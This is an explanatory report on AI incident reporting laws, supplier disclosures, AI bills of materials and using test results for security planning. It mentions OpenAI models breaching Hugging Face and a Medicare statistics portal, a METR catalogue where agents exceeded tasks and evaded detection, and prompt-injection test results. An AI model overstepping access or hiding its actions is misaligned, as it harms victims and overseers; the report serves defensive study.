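New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents may be less strict than it looks beside California's 15 days, because the developer may control when it starts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which the governor described the period as starting when a developer has determined that a critical safety incident has occurred. On that reading, a developer could spend three weeks deciding whether an event qualifies and still report on time. California's period runs from discovery, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

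Article 73 also lets a provider send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. A provider that rebuilds a faulty system overnight to restore service could break this rule, so its customers should expect it to preserve a copy first.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of these laws that deals directly with software components. Manufacturers must draw up a software bill of materials that lists at least the components a product includes directly (its top-level dependencies). They must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and have a policy for receiving reports of new ones. These duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting since September 2026. A top-level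 list might have missed LiteLLM in March 2026, because some users had it only as a dependency of another package.

An AI service run entirely on the supplier's own servers may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Cloud providers have separate duties under NIS2, the EU's law on the security of essential networks and services. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed changes to NIS2 were still under negotiation.

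### What firms that build on a model receive

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give firms that build on it, such as the benefits agency's supplier, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The Act's list of minimum contents includes:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the rules on acceptable use
- its release date, architecture and number of parameters
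- the software versions it works with
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of its training data

The file for regulators includes test results, but this list does not. A supplier could receive everything on the list and still not know how often the model follows instructions planted in a document. Developers of free and open-source models do not have to provide the listed information unless the model poses systemic risk.

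Signatories of the Code of Practice also agree to answer further requests from these firms within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. That is fast enough for planning but too slow for an incident in which attackers try stolen keys within hours. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the full Code by late 2025. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among those that had not signed. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act, but they have not agreed to the 14-day limit.

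A firm can also acquire a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. If it uses a general assistant to decide who gets benefits, the system becomes high-risk and the firm becomes responsible for the documentation. The original supplier must then provide the necessary information unless, according to the law firm Steptoe, it expressly ruled out such a change. A buyer planning such a change should check the supplier's terms for that exclusion.

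California's law doesn't require developers to give an equivalent set of documents to firms that build on their models. These firms get the published framework and transparency report, and anything else depends on their contract with the developer.

### What deployers receive

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give deployers instructions for use. These must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, along with known circumstances that could make the system dangerous. They must also explain how people can oversee the system, what maintenance and updates it needs, and how to collect and read its logs. A security team could use the known dangers to choose which failures to practise responding to, and the section on logs to check that it will have evidence after an incident. The instructions do not have to include a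 component list.

This right begins in December 2027 at the earliest, and many systems fall outside it. An assistant that only answered questions and retrieved files could leak those files, but it would probably not count as high-risk even if the benefits agency were in Europe, because it would not evaluate anyone's eligibility.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep any of the system's logs it controls for at least six months. Providers have no equally general duty to tell every customer about an incident. The closest is Article 20, which applies when a provider has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules. The provider must then correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system, and inform deployers where applicable. But a system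 can cause a serious incident without breaking the rules, and in the first days nobody may know whether it broke them.

The Cyber Resilience Act has a stronger duty to notify users. When a manufacturer learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, it must inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk. If it does not do this in time, the national response team may inform them instead. This is close to what the agency would want, at least for products the Act covers. But the manufacturer does not have to give users the software bill of materials, so users may learn that a product is vulnerable without being able to search the rest of their software for the same component.

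### Reports that stop at the regulator

An incident report can satisfy SB 53 and still leave deployers uninformed. According to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a report must contain the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The insurance publisher IRMI lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes the products or customers affected, the model version involved, or what a customer should do.

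The Office of Emergency Services may share reports with other state and federal bodies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity. A state benefits agency might conceivably receive a report that way, but a hospital or private employer would not. They could not get it through a public-records request either, and the state's anonymised yearly summaries will not help a deployer identify its product.

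Some incidents fall outside this system. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the narrower coverage a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked for a stronger version in August.

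An Australian case from the same summer shows how disclosure can be delayed when nobody has a clear duty to warn the affected party. One of OpenAI's research models got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health-insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The prime minister complained about the delay in disclosure, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

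Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI says it discovered the access in mid-August, and it emailed a public inbox at the agency on 10 September. The agency read the email the next day, told Australia's signals-intelligence agency on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

About two months passed before OpenAI knew, just under another four weeks before it told anyone at the agency, and another 12 days before the agency asked a question. A legal duty to notify affected parties could have shortened only the second period. Better monitoring at OpenAI might have shortened the first, and a staffed security contact at the agency might have shortened the third. Like Hugging Face, Services Australia was a victim, not a customer, so it had no contract to rely on.

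### How much developers actually disclose

Published reports have a different weakness. They describe the developer's model rather than the system a deployer runs. A transparency report on the model inside the agency's assistant cannot show whether the supplier left a filter off or gave the assistant permission to edit records. Two research projects have measured how much companies publish, one about models and the other about finished agents.

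The Foundation Model Transparency Index by Wan and colleagues scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. The team contacted 23 developers and scored 13. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores, and these disputes raised the average score by almost ten points.

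The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. The paper gives Anthropic's score as both 43 and 46. The 2024 average was 58, but the drop does not mean that companies became much more secretive, because the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, changed most of the others, often to make them stricter, and scored a different group of companies. Some companies did stop disclosing some information, though. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

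The total score is a poor guide for a security team because it gives the water used in training as much weight as the results of risk tests. The individual scores are more useful.

| What a responder might look for | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Measures against theft of the model's weights | 8 |
| Other models from which the company derived this one | 7 |
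| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Measured effects of safeguards | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The change logs are the most encouraging finding, because the date of a change was the key clue in LiteLLM's caching fault. But at least six of the 13 companies did not explain how they number and retire versions, so a customer may see that a model has changed without knowing whether its own product has moved to the new version. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI measured their safeguards. For the other ten companies, a deployer could at most learn that a safeguard existed, and would have had to test it to find out whether it worked.

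Finished products are less well documented. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. They filled in 45 items of information on each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, without testing the agents or giving them an overall score. They gave each developer four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

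The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information on outside testing. Only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety items, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information on one.

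Products for businesses, the kind an agency or hospital would buy, did worst, with two-thirds of their applicable safety entries blank, against 44% for chat products. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored highest in the transparency index, but the two projects measured different things. IBM and Writer documented their models well, whereas much of the agent index covers companies that add tools and workflows to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Good information about a model can therefore be lost when another company builds a product on it.

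For example, businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to set up their own agents, and no single document could describe the running system unless both HubSpot and the business customer contributed to it. The customer decides what its agents may do and whether they need approval, and HubSpot cannot foresee every choice. The customer, in turn, cannot inspect the model. HubSpot named the company that tested Breeze's security by trying to break into it, but did not publish the method or the results.

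A company with a blank entry may still have done testing. Business suppliers often share reports privately under a confidentiality agreement, and neither index would count those. The researchers also didn't check whether the published claims were true. Both indexes describe products from 2025, before most of the new laws could have had an effect, so they are best read as a baseline for later editions. Eighteen of the 30 agents had a programme through which outsiders could report vulnerabilities, and a deployer with no other contact can start there.

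### Attackers and trade secrets

Companies that publish little have some good reasons. A list of exact component versions lets an attacker look up known flaws in each one. A full description of a filter helps an attacker get past it, and a red-teaming report (the record of deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) may include attacks that still work. Competitors could learn from a supplier's instructions to its model or from its choice of training data.

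Wan and colleagues argue that a company can describe its protections against theft of model weights in enough detail to satisfy their indicator with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google both did so, though they cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Their argument is a fair answer to anyone who would keep the whole subject secret, but it does not show that more detailed disclosures would be safe, since the indicator requires only a general description.

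The commercial objection to disclosure also has limits. IBM disclosed all 34 indicators about the resources behind its model, including data sources and costs, and still sells it. But IBM markets its openness to business customers, and a company whose advantage lies in its training methods might lose more. Wan and colleagues also note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from naming their training data, and that publishing risks could help someone sue. A supplier that cites trade secrets when a deployer asks for information may therefore be concerned about legal liability.

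Defenders of disclosure have three replies. One is tiered access, which gives more detail to readers who need it more. The AI Act already works roughly this way. The regulator gets a full file, firms that build on a model get a shorter one, and the public gets a summary. California similarly lets large developers confidentially submit assessments of the risks from their internal use of models.

Tiered access does not protect details that many people hold. If a supplier sends its component list to 500 customers, an attacker can steal it from the one with the weakest security, or become a customer. A confidentiality agreement lets the supplier sue after a leak, but it cannot make the list secret again. A customer that competes with the supplier can learn from whatever it receives. Restricting documents also cannot hide what any user can observe, such as which requests the system refuses.

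SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full version for five years. The description at least lets a reader see that something is missing and ask for it privately.

Redaction does not protect anything a reader can infer from the remaining text. If a supplier blacks out a component's version number but leaves the product's build date, an attacker can narrow the version down to a few candidates. A blacked-out paragraph under the heading "content filter" still reveals that the product has one. The supplier can prevent such inferences by removing more, but redacting exact versions and known gaps in a filter also withholds them from customers, whose incident responders need those details most.

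The remaining option is to delay publication until a fix exists, as is established practice for ordinary software flaws. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must publish information about a vulnerability once it has released a security update. In justified cases, the manufacturer may wait until users have had a chance to install the update.

Delaying disclosure works well when the supplier can repair the flaw on its own servers, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. It works less well when customers have to install the fix, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Customers who update late are then exposed even if the supplier publishes nothing. Delay offers no lasting protection for trade secrets, which lose their value whenever they are disclosed. It also has no clear end point when a weakness has no complete fix. A supplier can block one form of prompt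 injection, but nobody has a patch that makes a language model reliably ignore every malicious instruction it reads. Waiting for one would leave deployers unaware of a danger they could reduce today by limiting which files the assistant can open. If attackers are already using a flaw, keeping it secret mostly prevents defenders from learning about it.

A supplier can decide much of what to disclose item by item, by comparing how much each detail would help a responder with how much it would help an attacker. Every deployer should have the date of the last model change, the place where the logs are stored and the way to switch the system off, because these details help the agency a great deal and would be of little use to an intruder. Working attack prompts should stay with the supplier, the regulator and perhaps an auditor, while the agency needs to know only what kind of attack succeeded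 and what it could reach. It is harder to decide who should receive an exact component list, because an entry that lets the agency find a compromised library in minutes would also show an attacker that the agency uses that library.

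## Inventories of AI components

The agency has to decide what to ask for before it argues with its supplier about who may see an exact component list. *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) describes what an AI component inventory should contain. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published it in May 2026. The group states that the elements are not mandatory and create no new requirements, though some countries' laws may already require some of them. A supplier can ignore the rest unless a customer writes them into a contract.

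### Seven clusters of information

The group sorted 50 elements into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the inventory, when and with which tool; how components depend on each other | Is the record older than the attack? |
| System properties | 9 | The models, databases and software in the system; how data moves between them | Which outside services receive claimants' data? |
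| Models | 13 | Identity, version, hash, training method and ancestry of each model | Do we run the tampered model or a descendant of it? |
| Datasets | 10 | Source, content, sensitivity and hash of the data used during a model's life | Did our model learn from the poisoned dataset? |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; a link to a hardware list | Do our servers use the flawed firmware? |
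| Security properties | 4 | Safeguards, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities | Which filter should have stopped this? |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security measurements; operating figures such as uptime | How well did the model resist manipulation in tests? |

A library such as LiteLLM could appear in any of three clusters. The system cluster covers software dependencies, the model cluster covers packages that a model needs, and the infrastructure cluster covers third-party libraries that run the system. A responder therefore has to search the whole record. Several elements can also consist only of a link to a document, such as a model card (a publisher's description of its model). A person can read the document, but a program searching a hundred inventories may be unable to extract anything from it, and the publisher can change it later.

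The group decided not to make an AI system's level of autonomy a separate element, although knowing it could help a responder judge the damage from a compromise. An organisation that runs agents therefore needs its own record of what each agent may do without approval.

ANSSI, the French agency in the group, promises faster responses to vulnerabilities and breaches on its web page *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), but cites no measurements. The joint guidance is more cautious and states that an inventory is not enough by itself and has to feed vulnerability scanners and be used alongside security advisories.

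### A sample record

An inventory for the benefits agency's assistant might include the entries below. The names and values are invented, and a real inventory would be a structured text file with many more entries.

| Entry | Sample value | What a responder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and stage | 2 March 2026, after the build | See whether the record predates a bad release |
| Library identifier | `pkg:pypi/model-router@2.4.1` | Match the exact package and version to a security notice |
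| Model name and version | Exemplar-8B, version 1.3 | Find every system that uses a withdrawn version |
| Model hash | SHA-256: 9f2c…e07a | Check that the file in use is the file on record |
| Lineage | Fine-tuned from Exemplar-Base 1.0 | Find models that may have inherited a flaw |
| Training dataset | Claims-Dialogues 2025; origin unknown | Find models that learned from a poisoned dataset |
| Data flow | Question → supplier's server → model; server can read claimant files | See what an intruder could have read and which connection to cut |

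The library identifier is a package URL, a standard one-line format that lists the public index, the package and the version. Searching for it is more reliable than searching for a plain name, because suppliers may write the same name in different ways, such as "Model Router" and "model_router".

A hash is a checksum computed with a named method, here SHA-256. Responders can use it to find a tampered file even if someone has renamed it, but it matches only exact copies. If a supplier compresses a model to run on cheaper hardware, the new file has a different hash, so a search for the original's hash will miss it. The lineage entry could still lead the responder to the compressed copy.

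These entries help establish whether a system is affected, and the data-flow entry then helps determine how urgently to act. A compromised library on a server that can read claimants' files is an emergency, while the same library in a tool that drafts press releases can probably wait until morning.

### The general rules and the two file formats

AI systems are also ordinary software, so the G7 elements add to the general minimum elements for an SBOM. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced the 2021 baseline for those general elements on 29 July. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote it with 17 partner organisations from around the world. The document creates no new requirements either.

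The 2021 baseline covered only top-level dependencies, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act still does. The new baseline covers every component, including the dependencies of dependencies, and calls for a new SBOM with each new version of the software. It adds hashes, the name of the tool that produced the SBOM, and the stage of development at which the tool ran.

Suppliers that leave out required information should now also say whether they don't know it or are withholding it. A responder can press a supplier for a withheld version number, but asking for one the supplier doesn't know would probably waste time.

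Two file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are in wide use, and CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that works with others. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces their history. A community project released SPDX in 2011 to record what software packages contain and which licences apply to them. OWASP released CycloneDX in 2018 to trace vulnerabilities through dependencies. CycloneDX added fields for models and data in June 2023, and SPDX added them in 2024.

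How well the formats suit AI depends on what a buyer wants to record. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared both formats with their own list of security fields for models. SPDX 3.0 covered a model's identity and test results well, while CycloneDX 1.6 covered little beyond basic identity. Neither had a dedicated place for the results of scanning a model file for hidden code. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) found that both formats can list a dataset but neither properly links it to the model trained on it. An agency would need that link to find models trained on a poisoned dataset.

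### Searching 120 systems

Suppose the agency runs 120 AI systems when a maintainer announces that attackers have tampered with a component. Eighteen of the systems contain the bad version, though nobody at the agency knows this yet. The agency holds inventories for 80% of its systems, and where an affected system has an inventory, there is a 90% chance that it lists the component correctly. The search might go like this:

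1. Copy the component's identifier, the bad version numbers, their hashes and the hours they were available from the security notice.
2. Search every inventory for them, including components nested inside other components.
3. Compare dates. An inventory from before the bad release can show that a system uses the component, but cannot show that the system avoided the bad version.
4. Look for statements from suppliers. CISA describes machine-readable advisories, such as the format called VEX, in which a supplier can declare whether a vulnerability affects its product.
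5. Contain the systems that match, and ask suppliers about any system the inventories can't settle.

The search finds 18 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 12.96 affected systems on average, or about 13. It misses about five.

| Result of the search | Systems | Affected systems among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory lists the bad version | 13 | 13 |
| Inventory shows no match | 83 | 1.4 |
| No inventory | 24 | 3.6 |

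The agency knows which 24 systems have no inventory, and if it asks their suppliers, it can expect to find three or four of the five affected systems it has missed. The other one or two are among 83 systems that appear unaffected, so nobody has a reason to check them.

With the inventories, the agency can act on 13 systems immediately and question the suppliers of 24, instead of asking about all 120. This has saved a lot of time, even though the inventories omitted more than a quarter of the affected systems.

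The arithmetic assumes that affected systems are as likely as any others to have an inventory. That may be too optimistic, because a supplier that provides good records may also be better at avoiding bad components. If only half of the affected systems had inventories, the search would find about eight and miss ten. The example also assumes no false alarms.

### How complete real inventories are

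The 90% in the example is a guess, because the available studies mostly measure whether an entry exists, not whether it is correct. The largest such study of AI inventories, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), ran OWASP's free inventory generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator scores its own output out of 100 based on which fields it could fill.

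The average score was 54.31, and no inventory scored above 68.7. The inventories nearly always included the basic identifying fields but lacked much of the AI-specific information.

| Field | Share of inventories that include it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Training or other datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 10% |
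| Description with real content | 0.22% |

The last row shows why counting fields can mislead. Almost every inventory had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Erfan and colleagues found no inventory with an entry for intended use. A count of zero among nearly 98,000 models suggests that the generator may have missed information on some of the pages, and the researchers acknowledge that its method may affect the results. The study therefore measures what this tool can extract from public pages, and suppliers may hold better records privately.

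If the attackers had poisoned a dataset instead of a library, the agency would find about six of the 18 affected systems (18 × 0.8 × 0.39), because only 39% of inventories list datasets. Even this estimate assumes that every dataset entry is complete and correct.

Ordinary SBOMs have gaps too. In *No Edges, No Verdict*, Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026) examined a collection of 78,612 SBOMs from public code. Of the 77,092 that a program could read, 52.9% did not record which components depended on which, although the 2021 baseline required it. In another 8.8%, most components had no recorded link to any other. One automated system had produced nearly half the collection, but even without its files, 42.3% lacked the dependency information.

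Missing links are dangerous if a program treats them as evidence of safety. Some tools rank vulnerabilities by whether the main program can reach the flawed component, and may rate a flaw as harmless if the SBOM shows no path to that component. In a small test of his own ranking system on 18 SBOMs, Zięba-Kozarzewski found that this rule hid five of 14 vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited, including the Log4j flaw. All five were in one deliberately vulnerable application, so the test doesn't show how common the problem is. Treating a missing link as "unknown" avoids this error.

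An SBOM is harder to rely on when a component isn't listed. CISA wants SBOMs to be thorough enough that recipients can conclude from a component's absence that a new vulnerability in it doesn't affect them. Current tools may not support that conclusion. Zięba-Kozarzewski cites an earlier study of 55,000 SBOMs in which consistency between tools in detecting packages was as low as 7.8% to 12.8%. CycloneDX lets suppliers declare that their lists are incomplete, but only 59 of the 61,691 CycloneDX files in his collection included any statement about completeness.

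The name of the tool was a better guide to whether an inventory listed dependencies. One widely used tool for the Go programming language always recorded them, while Gemnasium left them out 94% of the time. An agency can therefore learn something about an inventory's weaknesses from the tool name in its metadata and ask the supplier to use a better tool next time.

### Models behind an online service

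The agency's assistant uses a model that runs on the model developer's servers. The agency and its supplier exchange text with the model but have no copy of it. Nobody outside the developer can compute the model's hash, so the correct entry in that field is "unknown". The supplier can list its own libraries but not the developer's, unless the developer discloses them. The developer may also change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without renaming the service, so the inventory would look current even though it was out of date.

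Frequent changes are a problem for online software in general. CISA points out that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer. It suggests that customers could instead fetch a current snapshot automatically, but leaves the details to future work.

An inventory can still record which outside services a system calls, but it cannot show whether a service has quietly changed its model.

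Researchers have tried to test whether an AI service runs the model its provider claims. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains that this is difficult because users see almost nothing of how a service runs its model. A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Honest providers complicate the test as well. They choose how random the answers are, penalise repetition and add default instructions, usually without documenting any of it. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for these choices. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it:

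*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Undocumented settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the auditor adjusts one setting, the temperature, which controls randomness, until the scores balance around zero. Answers that still score above 3 are suspicious. The auditor flags the service if there are more of them than an honest service would normally produce.

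The researchers tested the method on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and it wrongly flagged each of them at most 6.9% of the time. They then simulated a provider that secretly answered a tenth of 200 requests with another model. The method detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It never detected the swap in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, and it caught only 7% of cases there when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. This is a serious weakness for a deployer that wants to know whether its service has moved between versions.

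The method also requires a copy of the claimed model, so it works only for models that anyone can download. *KBF* (2026) needs no copy because it compares a reseller's service with the official one. It detected all 155 substitutions in a test across 16 services and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. It could catch a reseller that passes off a cheap model as an expensive one. But it uses the official service as its reference, so it is not designed to show whether the developer has changed the model there.

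None of these tests could have helped with the LiteLLM compromise, because an infected server can keep returning perfectly normal answers.

### The Johns Hopkins pilots

Even when a supplier fills in every field, the customer may have no way to check the entries. Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory encountered this problem during three successive pilots, which led to a method called AI Risk Scanning (AIRS).

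In the first pilot, the team designed a detailed inventory with ten categories, from training data to limits on use. They found that a complete inventory was not enough to understand a model's security. Many entries relied on statements from the model's publisher that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand would have taken too much work at scale. The paper does not report how many entries were unverifiable.

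In the second pilot, the team applied the inventory to the laboratory's own generative-AI platform and to Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that Meta had not published. The team recommended recording a source and a level of confidence for each answer and accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. It also recommended separate questions for developers, who know about the training, and deployers, who manage the servers and updates.

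For the third pilot, the team replaced most of the descriptions with automatic checks. The resulting AIRS framework has 41 fields, and a program can fill in many of them by examining the model's files. The team tried it on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, a model that anyone can download. The checks blocked a file in a format that can run hidden code when opened, and rejected another file after the team changed a single byte.

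Checks on the model's behaviour were much less reliable. One check, for signs that the model had already seen certain test material, was run on only 30 items. It scored 0.65, against 0.51 in a control test, on a scale where 0.5 equals guessing and 1 is perfect. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using such checks to decide what to investigate further, not to approve a model.

The AIRS pilots covered one internal platform and one automatically scanned model, and the people who assessed the framework had also designed it. AIRS also leaves out connected tools, document stores and agents. The benefits agency could use it to examine a downloaded model, but not to find out whether the assistant had access to the wrong files.

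### Proving that a record is unaltered and proving that it is true

The most common remedy for doubtful records is a digital signature, which shows who signed an inventory and that nobody has changed it since. A signature cannot show that the inventory is accurate or complete, which CISA treats as separate matters. A supplier that believes its server runs version 2.4.1 of a library, when it runs 2.4.3, can sign an authentic inventory that lists the wrong version.

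Developers can also sign statements about how they made a model. Each statement, called an attestation, covers one step, such as "this code and this dataset produced this model file". Safronov and colleagues designed TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials) to link attestations into a chain. Each attestation includes hashes of the files involved, so training data, code or a model that is later changed no longer matches the record. If researchers find a flaw in a training library, a responder can follow the links to every model made with it.

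TAIBOM would fill the gap between datasets and models in the common formats. But its designers support their case by comparing its features with those of other formats in four situations, and the paper reports no measured trial. They also warn that "trusted" does not mean "secure", because the chain depends on honest signers and safe signing keys. They have not yet worked out how to withdraw attestations after someone finds that a dataset was poisoned, so for now the signatures on a model trained from that dataset would still pass every check.

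A developer could also lie in its attestations. To prevent this, *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a neutral platform should train the model. The developer uploads the data and settings but can't run its own code on the platform. The platform itself records the hashes and signs the inventory. In tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and barely slowed training.

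This evidence is stronger because it comes from a party that watched the training. But the prototype supports only a few approved kinds of training, for tasks such as sorting images, and covers nothing that happens after training. The largest AI companies seem unlikely to hand their training to an outside platform. Even if they did, a hash would prove only that a particular dataset was used, and that dataset could still be poisoned.

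Generating inventory entries automatically can reduce the work of keeping records, which proved unsustainable in the first Johns Hopkins pilot. *AIGen* (2026) uses a language model to write entries from a project's code and documentation. Its developers rated 91% of 124 entries from eight projects as perfect or good. But if the documentation gives the wrong training dataset, the generated entry can repeat the error.

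In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) instead generate the inventory while the system runs, so it can include components that the program loads along the way. They report that 96.2% of their tool's matches between vulnerabilities and components were correct. The test took place in a simulated research environment, and the figure does not show how many vulnerabilities the tool missed, which matters more to a responder.

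Of these remedies, only scanning, as in AIRS, lets a customer check some claims without trusting whoever made the record. Scanning requires access to the files, though, and it cannot determine where the training data came from.

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who issued the record, and that nobody changed it afterwards | Whether it was true when signed |
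| Linked attestations | That files still match what the signers recorded at each step | Whether the signers were honest and the data was safe |
| Neutral training platform | Which files went into training | What was hidden in the files; what happened after training |
| Automatic generation | What the code, documents or running system showed at the time | Errors in those sources; anything the tool could not see |
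| Scanning | The file's hash and format, and some hidden dangers | Where the training data came from; any model without a file |

For a model it has downloaded, the agency can check the signature on the inventory, compare the file's hash with the publisher's, and scan the file before anyone opens it. For the model behind its assistant, it can check the signature on the supplier's inventory, but it has to rely on the supplier for the accuracy of most of the contents. The confidence labels from the second Johns Hopkins pilot can show the person on the night shift which facts to confirm before relying on them. For example, an entry might be marked "supplier's statement, March 2026, not checked".

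## Test results as a basis for security planning

An inventory can show the night shift which model the assistant uses. Test results can give a rough estimate of how often that model will follow an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter, which the inventory can't show. Suppliers usually present test results as evidence that a product is good, but a security planner needs to know how the product fails, how often and how badly.

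### What a useful disclosure contains

A planner needs six facts about any test: the version and configuration of the system, which safeguards were on, the number of trials, the failure rate, the severity of the failures and the known limits of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports all six for a test of prompt injection through web pages. Fable is the publicly available version of Anthropic's most capable model, and Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted organisations.

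| Fact | Anthropic's browser test | Planning decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Final version of Fable 5.1 in Cowork, an Anthropic product that can operate a browser | Whether the result applies at all, or the deployer needs a new test before launch |
| Safeguards | One run with none; one with "auto mode", which scans incoming content and blocks dangerous actions | Which safeguards to require, and an alert if someone turns one off |
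| Trials | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts in each | How far to trust a low failure rate when setting usage limits |
| Failure rate | 2.64% of attempts without safeguards; 0% with auto mode | Whether a person must approve the system's actions |
| Severity | Low in every successful attack | What the system may read, change or send |
| Known limits | Testers developed the attacks against an older model | Which uses to postpone or rule out |

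Severity is the best guide for setting permissions, because tight permissions limit the damage whatever the failure rate. If the benefits agency's assistant can open only the file of the claimant it is talking to, a successful injection can leak only that file. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's guidance of March 2026 gives similar advice to design systems so that manipulation does limited harm even when it succeeds.

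Deployers still need to reassess a supplier's severity ratings for their own setting. A leak that Anthropic rates as low in a test might be serious at an agency that holds medical records. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more informative scale, which scores each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and by what it did to avoid detection. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both knowingly exceeded its task and acted to avoid detection, so a deployer should keep a log that the agent cannot edit.

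Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as deleting a record or changing the bank account that receives a payment. Staff who had to approve a thousand such actions a day would soon do so without reading them. Alerts work better for frequent events, including attacks that a safeguard blocked, since a sudden run of those suggests someone is probing the system. If the agency can't make the remaining risk tolerable in any of these ways, it should not deploy the system for that use.

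### From a failure rate to a risk

A failure rate that looks tiny can still make a failure likely over a year. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the assistant receives 500 documents with hidden instructions in a year.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 500 | Most attempts that keep the chance below 5% |
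|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39% | 51 |
| 1% | 99.3% | 5 |
| Up to about 0.3% (no successes in 1,000 trials) | Up to 78% | 17, if the rate is 0.3% |

The last row shows the limits of a perfect score. After 1,000 clean trials, the highest plausible rate is about 0.3%, found by solving (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05 for *p*. At any higher rate, 1,000 clean trials in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Three divided by the number of clean trials approximates this 95% bound.

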